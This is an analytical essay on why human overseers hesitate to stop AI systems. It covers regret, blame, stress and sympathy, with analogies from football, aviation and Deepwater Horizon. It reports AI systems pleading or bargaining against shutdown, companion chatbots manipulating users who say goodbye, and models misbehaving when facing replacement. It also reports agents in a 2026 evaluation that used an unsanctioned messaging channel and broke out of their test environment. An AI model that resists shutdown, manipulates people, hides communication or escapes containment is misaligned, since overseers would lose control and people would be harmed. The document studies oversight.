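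The earlier defeat mattered only if it was a sign of a problem with the team. In another experiment, both coaches ran amateur teams. When the teams had just lost to other amateurs, 38 of 50 students thought the passive coach would feel more regret. When the teams had lost to top professionals, as any amateur team would, only 27 of 50 did. Similarly, an overseer who leaves an AI agent running after it has leaked data once may expect to regret that choice if the agent leaks data again, but an earlier failure caused by a power cut would give the overseer little reason to act differently.

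Professional goalkeepers may offer an example of action bias, the preference for doing something when doing nothing would be better. A penalty kick reaches the goal so quickly that the keeper has to choose a direction at about the same time as the kicker. *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) analysed 286 penalties from top leagues and championships. Kickers aimed at the centre 29% of the time, but keepers stayed there only 6% of the time. Keepers saved 33% of the penalties when they stayed, 14% when they jumped left and 13% when they jumped right.

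The keepers' advantage from staying is smaller than it looks, because they stayed only 18 times and ten of those kicks happened to go to the centre. A keeper who stayed for every kick in the sample and saved the same 60% of the central ones would have stopped about 17% of the penalties, compared with about 12% for always jumping left and 11% for always jumping right. Even the 17% is uncertain, because the 60% save rate comes from only ten kicks.

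If a goalkeeper always stayed in the center, kickers would soon aim only at the sides. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) treats the penalty as a game in which each player responds to the other's habits, and adds data on 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga. It concludes that keepers choose almost as well as they could. This is a serious objection to the claim that action bias makes keepers save fewer penalties, and the penalty data alone do not establish that claim.

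According to The Psychologist, 15 of 32 top Israeli goalkeepers said their position would affect how bad they felt about letting in a penalty, and 11 of those 15 would feel worse if they had stayed in the centre. Cognition and Culture's *The social rationality of footballers* argues that it makes sense for players to avoid reproach as well as to win. That may be true for players, but someone overseeing an AI system who does the same protects their own reputation at the expense of the people the system affects.

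### Defaults, earlier outcomes and blame

Kahneman's norm theory explains both patterns. A bad outcome hurts more when people can easily imagine having avoided it, and they can most easily imagine having done the normal thing. Investors normally keep their shares and goalkeepers normally jump. If a company's rule is to pause any agent that requests access it does not need, an overseer who lets one carry on is making the unusual choice and should expect to regret it more if it goes wrong. The overseer should expect to regret a mistaken pause more if the company expects its agents to run without interruption, because pausing is then the unusual choice.

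A recent failure makes action seem normal, as with the coaches, but a missed opportunity can make people passive. *Dealing with Missed Opportunities* (van Putten, Zeelenberg and van Dijk, 2009) describes inaction inertia, in which people who miss an attractive chance to act become less likely to take a later one that is still good but less attractive. For example, an overseer might not contain a system on Monday, when doing so would have disrupted almost nothing. By Wednesday, containment would interrupt a customer's work. It may still be worthwhile, but choosing it means admitting that Monday would have been better.

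What people learn after a decision also affects how they judge it. In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, Ritov and Baron (1995) asked people to judge a decision to change a factory's production process. Participants preferred acting to not acting when they didn't know the outcome, or knew only that it was an improvement. Once they learned that the option not taken would have turned out even better, they judged acting as worse. Colleagues could likewise think worse of an overseer who stopped an AI system if a review later proves the system was harmless.

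The earlier example of an overseer who dreaded being blamed for a false alarm left out blame for a missed stop. To include both, let B be the loss the overseer expects to suffer personally for a needless stop, and M the loss they expect to suffer for a missed one, in the same units as S and H. The felt threshold is then

(S + B) / (S + B + H + M).

With S = 1 and H = 49 as before, different kinds of blame give very different thresholds.

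| Blame the overseer fears | B | M | Felt threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Some, for a needless stop only | 4 | 0 | 9% |
| A great deal, for a missed stop only | 0 | 50 | 1% |
| A great deal, for either mistake | 50 | 50 | 34% |
| In proportion to the harm | 4 | 196 | 2% |

The fourth row suggests that punishing missed and needless stops equally, though it may seem fair, makes overseers too reluctant to stop a system. If an overseer would lose their job for either mistake, the personal losses are equal and can outweigh S and H, so the threshold moves towards 50%. The overseer would then let a system with a 30% chance of doing serious harm keep running. To keep the threshold at 2%, a missed stop would have to bring 49 times as much blame as a needless one, but an organisation can't impose a penalty 49 times as great as dismissal. In practice, it would have to reduce the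 blame for needless stops.

This calculation assumes that overseers compare the two kinds of blame accurately, which no experiment has tested. Responsibility itself may also affect the choice. Ritov and Baron mention an earlier study in which people preferred action to inaction when the decision-maker was in a position of responsibility, as an overseer is.

### Decision inertia

Defaults and blame are weaker predictors of behaviour when every option looks terrible. A fire commander may have to choose between sending a crew into a building that could collapse and leaving people trapped inside. The psychologists Laurence Alison, Nicola Power and their colleagues studied how British emergency commanders handle such choices and found that the commanders often kept deliberating after no useful information was left to gather. The researchers call this decision inertia.

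Much of this work used long, realistic simulations. Van den Heuvel, Alison and Crego (2012) observed police commanders responding to a simulated terrorist threat. The commanders said their priority was to save life, but they deferred choices because they were uncertain about the situation, and avoided acting because they might have to answer for the result. In *Decision inertia* (2015), Alison, Power and colleagues analysed how teams from several emergency services responded to a simulated plane crash in a city. The teams were less likely to carry out decisions that had no deadline and required several agencies to agree.

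Power and Alison (2017) then interviewed 31 commanders from the police, fire and ambulance services about difficult incidents in their careers. The commanders described repeatedly going over the possible bad consequences of each option. This fits the idea that they were trying to avoid regret, but people's memories of why they hesitated are weak evidence of the cause. The simulations are also weak evidence of the cause, because the researchers did not vary how much regret the commanders expected. Slow communication between agencies could have caused some of the delays.

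The drift-diffusion model helps to distinguish a hard choice from inertia. If two options are equally bad, the evidence favors neither, so the drift v is zero and the mean decision time is a²/s². With a = 2 and s = 1, that is 4 units, only a third longer than the roughly 3 units taken by the calm overseer, whose evidence had a drift of 0.5. If the overseer insists on being surer and doubles the evidence threshold a to 4, the mean time rises to 16 units. The people in the building then wait 12 units longer for a decision that is no better, because the overseer still picks each option half the time.

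Waiting is reasonable when the next piece of information could change the decision, such as a doctor's opinion of the altered doses on the intensive care ward. Asking three colleagues in turn to read the same incomplete log probably couldn't change it, although the overseer would no longer be making the decision alone.

Acute stress may make people's choices depend more on the regret they expect to feel. In *Acute stress amplifies experienced and anticipated regret in counterfactual decision-making*, Wu, van Dijk and Li (2020) had 30 people hold a hand in ice water in front of a camera while another 30 used warm water. Fifteen minutes later, each person began making 80 choices between two wheels of fortune. After each spin, they saw what they had won or lost, then what the other wheel would have paid.

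A wheel carried a high risk of regret if its worst result was far below the other wheel's best. Both groups tended to avoid such wheels, but the stressed group gave the risk of regret about 20% more weight. Stress had no detectable effect on how people responded to the average payout or to the spread of outcomes. The effect on regret was very small (0.07 standard deviations). Participants also had to choose a wheel every time, so the experiment doesn't show that stress makes people do nothing. If the effect carries over to overseers at all, stress would add weight to whichever regret they already feared more.

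### Unstable approaches and the go-around

Airline pilots regularly have to decide whether to stop a landing, and they have a clear default. By a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet above the runway, the aircraft must be on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. If it isn't, the approach is unstable and the airline's rules normally require a go-around, in which the pilot breaks off the landing, climbs away and tries again. Both pilots know the rule, and either can usually call for a go-around.

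Pilots nearly always land even when their approach is unstable. In the 2017 final report of its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body that promotes aviation safety, found that about 3.5% of approaches were unstable and that pilots broke off the landing, known as going around, in only about 3% of those. The Foundation also estimated, from 16 years of accidents, that going around could have prevented 83% of cases in which an aircraft ran off the runway.

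Poor information explains little of this, because both pilots can see speed, height and rate of descent on their instruments. But roughly one in ten go-arounds involved a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, so S is not negligible. Some pilots who continued may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that landing was safer.

To find out why pilots continue, the project surveyed 2,340 of them about unstable approaches they had flown. Those who landed reported feeling less uneasy, perceiving less risk and talking less with the other pilot than those who went around. Many thought the criteria for a stable approach were too strict, and airline managers seldom challenged them for breaking the rule. The pilots already knew how each approach had ended, so a safe landing may have made them remember it as less frightening. Even so, these pilots seem to have felt too little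 fear of landing, and the survey gives little support to the idea that fear of blame for a go-around was the main problem.

Experience could have taught pilots not to worry. Almost every unstable approach ends in a safe landing, and each one makes the rule look more cautious than it needs to be. But a run of safe outcomes is weaker evidence than it seems. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true risk after n safe outcomes and no accidents could still be as high as about 3/n. A pilot who has landed safely from 100 unstable approaches cannot rule out a 3% risk of an accident on that evidence alone. Similarly, an overseer who has ignored 100 alerts without any harm cannot rule out a 3% risk, which is above the 2% threshold in the running example.

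Commitment to a plan is another likely cause. Aviation researchers use the term "plan continuation" for crews carrying on with their original plan although conditions have changed. Close to the runway, the plan is to land, and a go-around interrupts it regardless of the rules. So the default that affects people's regret may be what their colleagues usually do rather than what the rules require. In June 2026 OpenAI likewise had to decide whether to interrupt an evaluation that was under way, and chose not to stop it.

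Commercial pressure can strengthen a pilot's commitment to landing, since a go-around uses extra fuel and time. In a 1999 study of flights into Dallas/Fort Worth, Rhoda and Pawlak found that pilots were more likely to fly through thunderstorms when they were running more than 15 minutes late, and also when they were following another aircraft. The study did not measure emotion, so it cannot separate worry about the schedule from a calm calculation of the cost of delay.

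### The delay in disconnecting the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from a well in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. Transocean owned the rig, and BP had hired it to drill the well. The rig had an emergency disconnect system, which was supposed to seal the well and release the rig so that it could move away. Using it needlessly would have wasted days of work and a lot of money.

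The crew discounted warnings long before anyone considered disconnecting. That evening they lowered the pressure inside the well to check that its cement seal was holding. Pressure in the drill pipe kept returning to about 1,400 pounds per square inch, which meant the well was probably leaking. Some of the crew attributed the reading to a harmless "bladder effect", which experts later said did not exist. The crew repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow and went on with the job. This looks like plan continuation, because they accepted the result that allowed them to proceed and explained away the earlier reading.

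Drilling mud began to pour onto the rig floor between 9.40 and 9.43 p.m. The crew closed part of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed, and sent the flow into a separator on board. The flow soon overwhelmed it. They could have sent the flow over the side instead, which might have kept some of the gas away from the engines. The first explosion came at about 9.49.

Nobody tried to disconnect the rig until about 9.56. Christopher Pleasant, who looked after the seabed equipment, testified that when he reached the bridge and said he was going to disconnect, the captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. The rig's chief engineer recalled that the captain later agreed, but that somebody said they first needed approval from the offshore installation manager, who ran the drilling operation. The manager gave it when he arrived. Witnesses differed on the order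 of events and on when Pleasant pressed the disconnect button.

US Coast Guard investigators blamed the confusion partly on the rig's divided command. The installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and the captain took over when it was moving or in an emergency. The rig was on fire but still attached, so it was unclear who had authority. The Coast Guard concluded that this may have affected the decision to disconnect.

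Fear of disconnecting needlessly could also have contributed. The captain's reported words fit that explanation, but they fit others equally well. He may have thought that the blowout preventer had already sealed the well, or that he had no authority to give the order. He may also have been trying to calm a frightened man. Nobody measured what he felt, and unclear command would have slowed even a crew that had no fear of blame.

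The evidence that commercial pressure affected decisions is stronger for the hours and weeks before the explosion than for the decisions made on the bridge. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. The presidential commission on the disaster found that many decisions by BP and its contractors that increased the risk also saved time and money, whether or not that was their purpose. Once the rig was burning, the cost of a delayed well is very unlikely to have been the main concern.

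The seven minutes between the explosion and the attempt to disconnect may have made no difference. When Pleasant pressed the button, the lights on his panel changed but the rig stayed attached, probably because the explosion had damaged the cables to the seabed. An attempt before the explosion at 9.49 would have had a better chance. But the US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the drill pipe had probably already buckled inside the blowout preventer, so that the blades meant to cut it could not seal the well properly.

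## Sympathy for the machine being switched off

An overseer may also delay a shutdown because they feel sorry for the machine. People respond socially to things that talk or move by themselves, even when they know they are machines. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass called this the media equation in the 1990s. In their experiments, people were polite to computers and returned favours to them, as they would with people. But switching a machine off has no direct equivalent in how people treat each other, and the nearest comparisons are killing someone and putting them to sleep.

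Sympathy changes the decision threshold in a different way from fear of blame. An overseer wastes S only when the system was harmless. If being stopped is bad for the system itself, that loss occurs every time, even when stopping was right. Let W be this loss as the overseer feels it. Stopping then costs (1 − p)S + W, and it is cheaper than letting the system run when

p > (S + W) / (S + H).

With S = 1 and H = 49 as before, the threshold rises from 2% to 4% if the system's loss feels as bad as a needless stop, and to 10% if it feels four times as bad.

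### The iCat and Nao experiments

The first well-known experiment used the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable, cat-like face. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played a code-breaking game with the robot for eight minutes. Its suggestions were either good or poor, and its manner was either agreeable (it asked politely whether it could make a suggestion) or disagreeable (it insisted that it was its turn). Participants knew they would have to switch it off afterwards, which would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to plead, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial.

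| Average time to switch the robot off | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 34.5 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| Poor suggestions | 17.7 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so nearly all of this time was hesitation. In KAZU's radio report (2013), Bartneck recalled that people argued with the robot and apologised to it without turning the dial, though everyone eventually did. According to the original paper, they were alone with the robot and free to leave it on, although Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reported that an observing scientist forced them to turn it off.

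The averages come from only 38 people, with eight to eleven in each group, and Bartneck and colleagues advised "great care" in interpreting them. The robot also pleaded in every group, so the experiment can't show what difference the pleading made.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this question with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, Nao then objected, saying it was scared that "it will not brighten up again".

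Thirteen of those 43 (30%) left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 (2%) who heard no objection. When the researchers asked these 14 people why, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Three pointed out that they had been free to choose, two wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection. Some gave more than one reason. Among those who switched it off, people who heard the objection took 10.0 seconds on average, and the others took 4.7.

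The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was. In one version it joked and talked about its birthday, and in the other it kept strictly to the task. This made no significant difference to how many people left it on. People who met the sociable robot liked it more and felt more stress afterwards, but liking it did not make them hesitate longer. The longest delays, averaging 14.4 seconds, came when the businesslike robot objected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the outburst clashed with people's impression of the robot and that they needed time to make sense of it. An overseer who has no affection for a dull accounting agent might likewise hesitate over its plea because the plea is so unexpected.

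### Later experiments

In Horstmann's experiment, nobody had asked the participants to switch the robot off, and leaving it on had no downside for them. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) came closest to replicating it in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, but they told their 106 students beforehand to turn the robot, Nao, off at the end of a task. When the students were about to do so, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to. Thirty-five (33%) left it on despite the instruction, almost the same share as in Horstmann's experiment.

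The figure overstates how many people refused, because it includes those who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. They switched Nao off once the experimenter assured them that this would not harm it. The study also had no comparison group without the plea, so some of the 35 may have hesitated for other reasons. Participants who felt more tension about the request were more likely to comply with it.

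Some of these students had supervised the robot, while others had worked with it as an equal or only talked to it. The supervisors were about as likely as the others to leave it on. But supervisors who refused its request did so faster than other students who refused, and supervisors who complied took longer than others who complied. Authority over a system may therefore make it easier for some overseers to dismiss its plea, without reducing the number who give in.

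A firm order can override sympathy. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment that copied Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, with a robot in place of the person who appeared to receive electric shocks. The participants felt sorry for the robot, but all of them went up to the maximum voltage when the experimenter urged them on.

People can feel sympathy for a machine that has no face or voice. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were watching them, and then they switched it off. For half of the students, the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, and 17 of these 20 described the shutdown in negative terms, such as dying. For the other 20, the arm slowly folded itself up first, and only three described it negatively.

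A gentler shutdown could make switching off a robot less unpleasant, but it might also make the next shutdown harder. The students who saw the arm fold up rated it as more likeable, more intelligent and more lifelike, and people in the iCat experiment hesitated longer before switching off a robot that seemed agreeable and intelligent. Oberlender and Erel did not test a second shutdown.

All these robots performed scripted lines or movements, often with a hidden experimenter at the controls. A language model can write its own plea and adapt it to the person reading. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tests how models respond when a user tells them they will be shut down. It counts a model as resisting if it pleads, bargains, plays on the user's guilt or asks for a backup copy of itself. It does not measure whether people give in. There seem to be no experiments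 yet in which people must shut down a language model that argues back, so the effect of a tailored plea on an overseer is unknown.

### When a chatbot objects to goodbye

The nearest evidence comes from companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or partners, though their users are only trying to end a conversation and can still use the app afterwards. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined six popular apps. For each app, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user 200 times, each time exchanging four messages with a chatbot and then saying goodbye.

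Five of the apps answered with emotional manipulation in 37% of cases, from 14% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the user was hurting the chatbot, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

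| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity statistically explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because angry people wrote back briefly to tell the chatbot off. Guilt explained none of the effects, and the reply that appealed to it most openly kept people for the shortest time of the five. Many people were just being polite. Of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative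 reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered courteously.

In another experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt might matter more in a long relationship, but none of their experiments could test this.

An overseer may find curiosity harder to resist than pity because it can look like diligence. A hospital's AI system might respond to a shutdown notice by writing that it has found an error in a patient's records. That could be true and important, and reading on might be right. But if the system is leaking records in the meantime, even the extra 80 seconds or so that the hint added in the experiment could be harmful. The overseer could stop the system first and then look for the error in the saved records.

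### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Users' attachment to a model can also affect a shutdown, even if the people deciding feel none. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some said the change had disrupted their work, and others said they had lost a friend. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and it returned within days. He later called the sudden withdrawal a mistake and wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies.

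On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Users had also had six months to get used to GPT-4o's successors.

Attachment probably contributed to the reversal in August, but so did the disrupted work, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o as a commercial decision to replace a product, not to prevent an imminent disaster, so it could bring the model back without admitting that it was accepting such a risk. The model's dangers were still in dispute, and lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 blamed it for suicides and delusions. If those claims are right, restoring GPT-4o exposed users to a danger that those grieving its loss would have found hard to see.

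The users' grief was a real loss to people, whatever one thinks about the model. Users of the companion app Replika had earlier described something like bereavement after the company removed its erotic role-play. In the formula, this loss belongs with W, because attached users lose the model whether or not it was dangerous. An overseer can take the loss into account without being mistaken about machines.

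### Whether the sympathy is a mistake

Bartneck thinks people have no reason to hesitate before switching off today's robots. He told Popular Science that they hesitate because they perceive robots as somewhat alive, especially when switching them off would destroy a memory or personality. In the experiments, at least, that perception was plainly wrong. When Nao said it was afraid of the dark, a researcher had written the line and a hidden experimenter made the robot say it. If such lines work, anyone who wants a system to keep running has a reason to include them, as the companion apps show.

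Other researchers think uncertainty gives some reason for care. In the 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests that matter morally. They did not claim this of any existing system. On this view, an overseer who thinks a system is very unlikely to have interests can still give the possibility some weight.

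The weight an AI's welfare should get depends on how likely the system is to have interests and how bad shutting it down would then be. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has interests, and that shutting it down would then be as bad as ten needless stops. The expected harm to the system, W, is then 0.1 needless stops, which raises the threshold for stopping only from 2% to 2.2%. An overseer moved by a plea might instead feel that W is 4, which raises the threshold to 10%. In this example, the overseer can take AI welfare seriously and still be far too reluctant to stop the system.

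But if every running copy counts separately, a thousand copies would raise W to 100, and no probability of harm would be high enough to justify stopping them. Someone who accepts the 1% estimate therefore has to decide whether stopping many copies of one model harms many beings, one, or none. Philosophers haven't settled this, and an overseer can't settle it during an alert.

The plea is weak evidence that the system has interests. Language models learn from human writing, in which characters facing death often beg for their lives, so a model could produce a moving plea without feeling anything. Suppose that 90% of systems with feelings would plead, and 80% of those without. An overseer who thought there was a 1% chance that the system had feelings should then raise that estimate to only about 1.1% after reading the plea. The iCat experiment suggests that people's sympathy depends on other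 things, such as the machine's good manners and skill at a game.

Uncertainty about a system's welfare isn't always a reason to keep it on. If the system can suffer, it may be suffering while it runs, and stopping it could be a kindness. Its possible interest in continuing also isn't enough to decide whether to stop it when people are in danger. Bartneck and a defender of AI welfare could agree to stop an agent that is attacking a hospital, and disagree only about whether to delete it afterwards.

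### Preserving the weights

Keeping a model's weights makes that disagreement less pressing. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models. Its reasons included possible model welfare, the value of old models to users and researchers, and safety, since some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

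An overseer who knows that the weights are safely stored can treat a shutdown more like a long pause. If this cuts the loss to a tenth, W falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in the example with one system, and the threshold is almost back to 2%. With a thousand copies, W falls from 100 to 10 and the threshold is 22%. That is still high, but the overseer could at least stop a system that was likely to do harm.

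A running agent may have built up notes, conversations and unfinished work that exist only in its memory files, so saving its weights alone would not preserve them. Anyone who thinks the agent's personality lies partly in those files would want to save them too. Investigators would also want them, because they may show what the agent did.

Preserving a model does not bring it back for the people who miss it. Anthropic's commitment covers storage and does not promise continued access. The users who protested about GPT-4o wanted to talk to it, so a stored copy they could not use would have been little comfort.

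Storing a model's weights also carries a small continuing risk, because someone could steal them or restart a dangerous model. But unlike deletion, it leaves a chance to correct a mistake. That chance usually justifies the risk when the developer stopped the model as a precaution. The case for preservation is weaker if the model's main use is making weapons.

### Students and trained overseers

Most participants in the switching-off experiments were students meeting a humanoid robot for the first time. None of the 106 participants in Hungary had any experience with one. Participants in these experiments had little to lose by leaving the robot on, and some may have thought its plea was a test of their character. People who oversee an AI system know roughly how it works and may be responsible for the people it could harm. Many also watch it through logs and dashboards, which evoke less sympathy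 than a small robot that says it is scared.

Even trained people can become attached to machines. For her dissertation, *The Quiet Professional* (2013), Carpenter interviewed 23 members of US military bomb-disposal teams about the robots they used every day. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Soldiers can get emotionally attached to robots*, they acknowledged feelings such as frustration, anger and sadness about the robots, but said that attachment did not affect their performance. They may be right, since sending the robot towards a bomb protects a colleague. But soldiers have good reason to say this even if it isn't true, and interviews can't show whether someone hesitated briefly.

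Familiarity could therefore make a system easier or harder to switch off. An engineer who has seen a model produce many different pleas in testing may feel nothing at the next one. An engineer who has worked with the same model daily for a year and relies on its help may find it harder to switch off than any of the students found Nao. A ten-second delay would rarely matter unless the system was acting at machine speed. Leaving the system on, as about a third of the students who heard a plea did, would be far more serious, but the machine they left on was doing no harm.

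## Human overseers of AI: experiments and the decisions of 2026

Few experiments on emotion have put anyone in charge of an AI system that could do harm. Four studies come closer than most. In three of them, people under stress or pressure decided whether to follow an AI's advice, and in the fourth they monitored a simulated delivery drone. Staff at OpenAI faced real decisions about potentially harmful AI systems several times in the summer of 2026. The company has published a detailed account of their actions that doesn't cover their emotions.

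### Stress and trust in an AI's advice

For *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation* (2023), McGuire and Bernkopf put people under stress in the usual way, by having them give a speech and do mental arithmetic. They also used money to motivate some participants. Everyone then tried to learn a pattern over many rounds, with advice from a reliable AI partner and an unreliable one, which alternated every ten rounds.

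Stress and having money at stake both affected how people relied on the reliable partner, and money had the larger effect. Neither made much difference with the unreliable partner. People took longer to reject advice than to accept it, especially when it came from the reliable partner, and stressed participants with money at stake were the slowest.

McGuire and Bernkopf suggest that the slow decisions involved more deliberate thinking. Stress may instead have made it harder to keep the pattern in mind. Either way, an overseer might be slow to overrule a monitoring tool that has usually been right, and even slower under stress.

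In *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026) had 36 people read about a Covid-19 emergency and imagine themselves in it for three minutes. The emergency was mild, moderate or severe, with 12 people in each group. Participants then made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to buy. After each choice, an on-screen adviser called NAO (not the robot of the same name) recommended an option they could switch to.

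People who had imagined the severe emergency trusted the adviser less than those who had imagined the mild one, rating it 3.7 instead of 4.7 on a seven-point scale. But they did not follow its advice significantly less often. When buying supplies for a group, they switched to its recommendation in 55% of the cases where it disagreed with them, compared with 30% for those who had imagined the mild emergency. Six of the 12 said in interviews that they relied on the adviser more when other people's supplies were at stake.

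The difference between 55% and 30% could be due to chance. It amounts to about 0.7 standard deviations, and a comparison of two groups of 12 reliably detects only differences of about 1.2 or more. The choices also had no right answers. If the pattern is real, stressed overseers might distrust an AI system but trust themselves even less, and so still defer to it when other people could get hurt.

### Money, deadlines and wrong advice

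In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people in the United States to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which most people do little better than chance. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of an AI, a simple text classifier, and then gave a final answer. The researchers picked reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time.

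Each participant judged 24 reviews. For eight of them, a correct answer earned 50 cents. For another eight, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. For the remaining eight, participants earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

The 30-second deadline made people hurry more than they needed to. They took about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 seconds when they had no limit, and their accuracy fell slightly. The threat of losing money didn't make them take more time, although Haduong and Smith had expected it to.

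Pressure also made people worse at resisting bad advice. The researchers measured how often people who had first answered correctly kept their answer when the AI wrongly disagreed. The threat of losing money lowered this rate by 6% among people who saw only the AI's verdict, and by 8% among those who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT had made up these explanations to fit the verdict and could have done the same for the opposite verdict. The deadline also lowered the rate significantly in the ChatGPT group. Pressure had no clear effect on how often people accepted good advice.

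An overseer under pressure might similarly defer to a monitoring tool that wrongly labels an agent harmless or dangerous. The participants had less than a dollar at stake on each review, so the effect might be quite different for someone who could lose a job or cause a death.

### Responsibility for a drone

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) gave 274 people a task more like an overseer's. Each person watched ten 40-second videos from a drone that flew itself until it ran into trouble, such as bad weather. An alarm then sounded, and ten seconds later the video stopped. The participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all.

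For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available. In the first nine situations, the remaining actions always included the right one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one failure before answering questions about responsibility.

People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than people who had more. They also felt they had understood less and had less influence on what happened. But people with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so people can feel responsible for an outcome they couldn't prevent merely because they had a choice.

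When the AI removed some of the wrong actions, leaving two or four, participants chose no more accurately than those with six. Only those left with a single action did better, and the AI had in effect made the decision for them. They rejected that action about 3% of the time. Accepting it was sensible in this experiment because doing nothing could not save the drone, but the same compliance would be dangerous if a faulty AI left only the wrong action.

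Felt responsibility matters to the study of emotion because it helped explain how much regret people expected the football coaches to feel. An overseer who feels less responsible may worry less both about stopping a system needlessly and about failing to stop one when they should. The drone experiment did not test whether this changes what people do.

None of the four experiments tests whether emotion changes a decision to stop, contain or release an AI system. In the first three, the AI only gave advice and could do no harm by continuing to run. In the fourth, the drone could crash, but the researchers varied the number of actions available to people, not their emotions.

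### Approval fatigue

Someone who oversees AI agents every day may not stay as alert as a participant in a half-hour experiment can. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using such systems for long periods weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

Agents often ask their users for permission to continue. After many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Users also have to police the agent while wanting it to finish its work. They lose track of what it is doing because it produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them. Over time they may also forget how to do the task themselves, and so fail to recognise the agent's mistakes.

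In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation. The better a machine works without help, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues present an argument, not a new experiment. Much of their evidence on AI comes from people using chatbots and coding tools, who differ from staff whose job is to stop a dangerous system. Some inattention may also be reasonable. Suppose one request in 1,000 would lead to serious harm 49 times as bad as a needless stop, and careful reading would catch 90% of those requests. Reading a request carefully then prevents an expected harm equal to about 0.04 needless stops. If the time and delay involved are worse than that, skimming is the better policy. Overseers would have more reason to read carefully if an agent asked less often, and only about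 riskier actions.

If approval fatigue does affect overseers, the danger is that they will feel too little alarm. An overseer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may feel nothing when a dangerous one arrives, much as most airline pilots who landed from unstable approaches reported little unease.

### The alert of 27 June

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI used an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company did not intend to release. They worked as agents in isolated test environments, and OpenAI switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. In July some of these agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

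Staff had a chance to intervene two weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents in the evaluation, which were exchanging messages over a channel they were not meant to have. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, another team had seen an agent use such a channel and agents reach the internet without permission.

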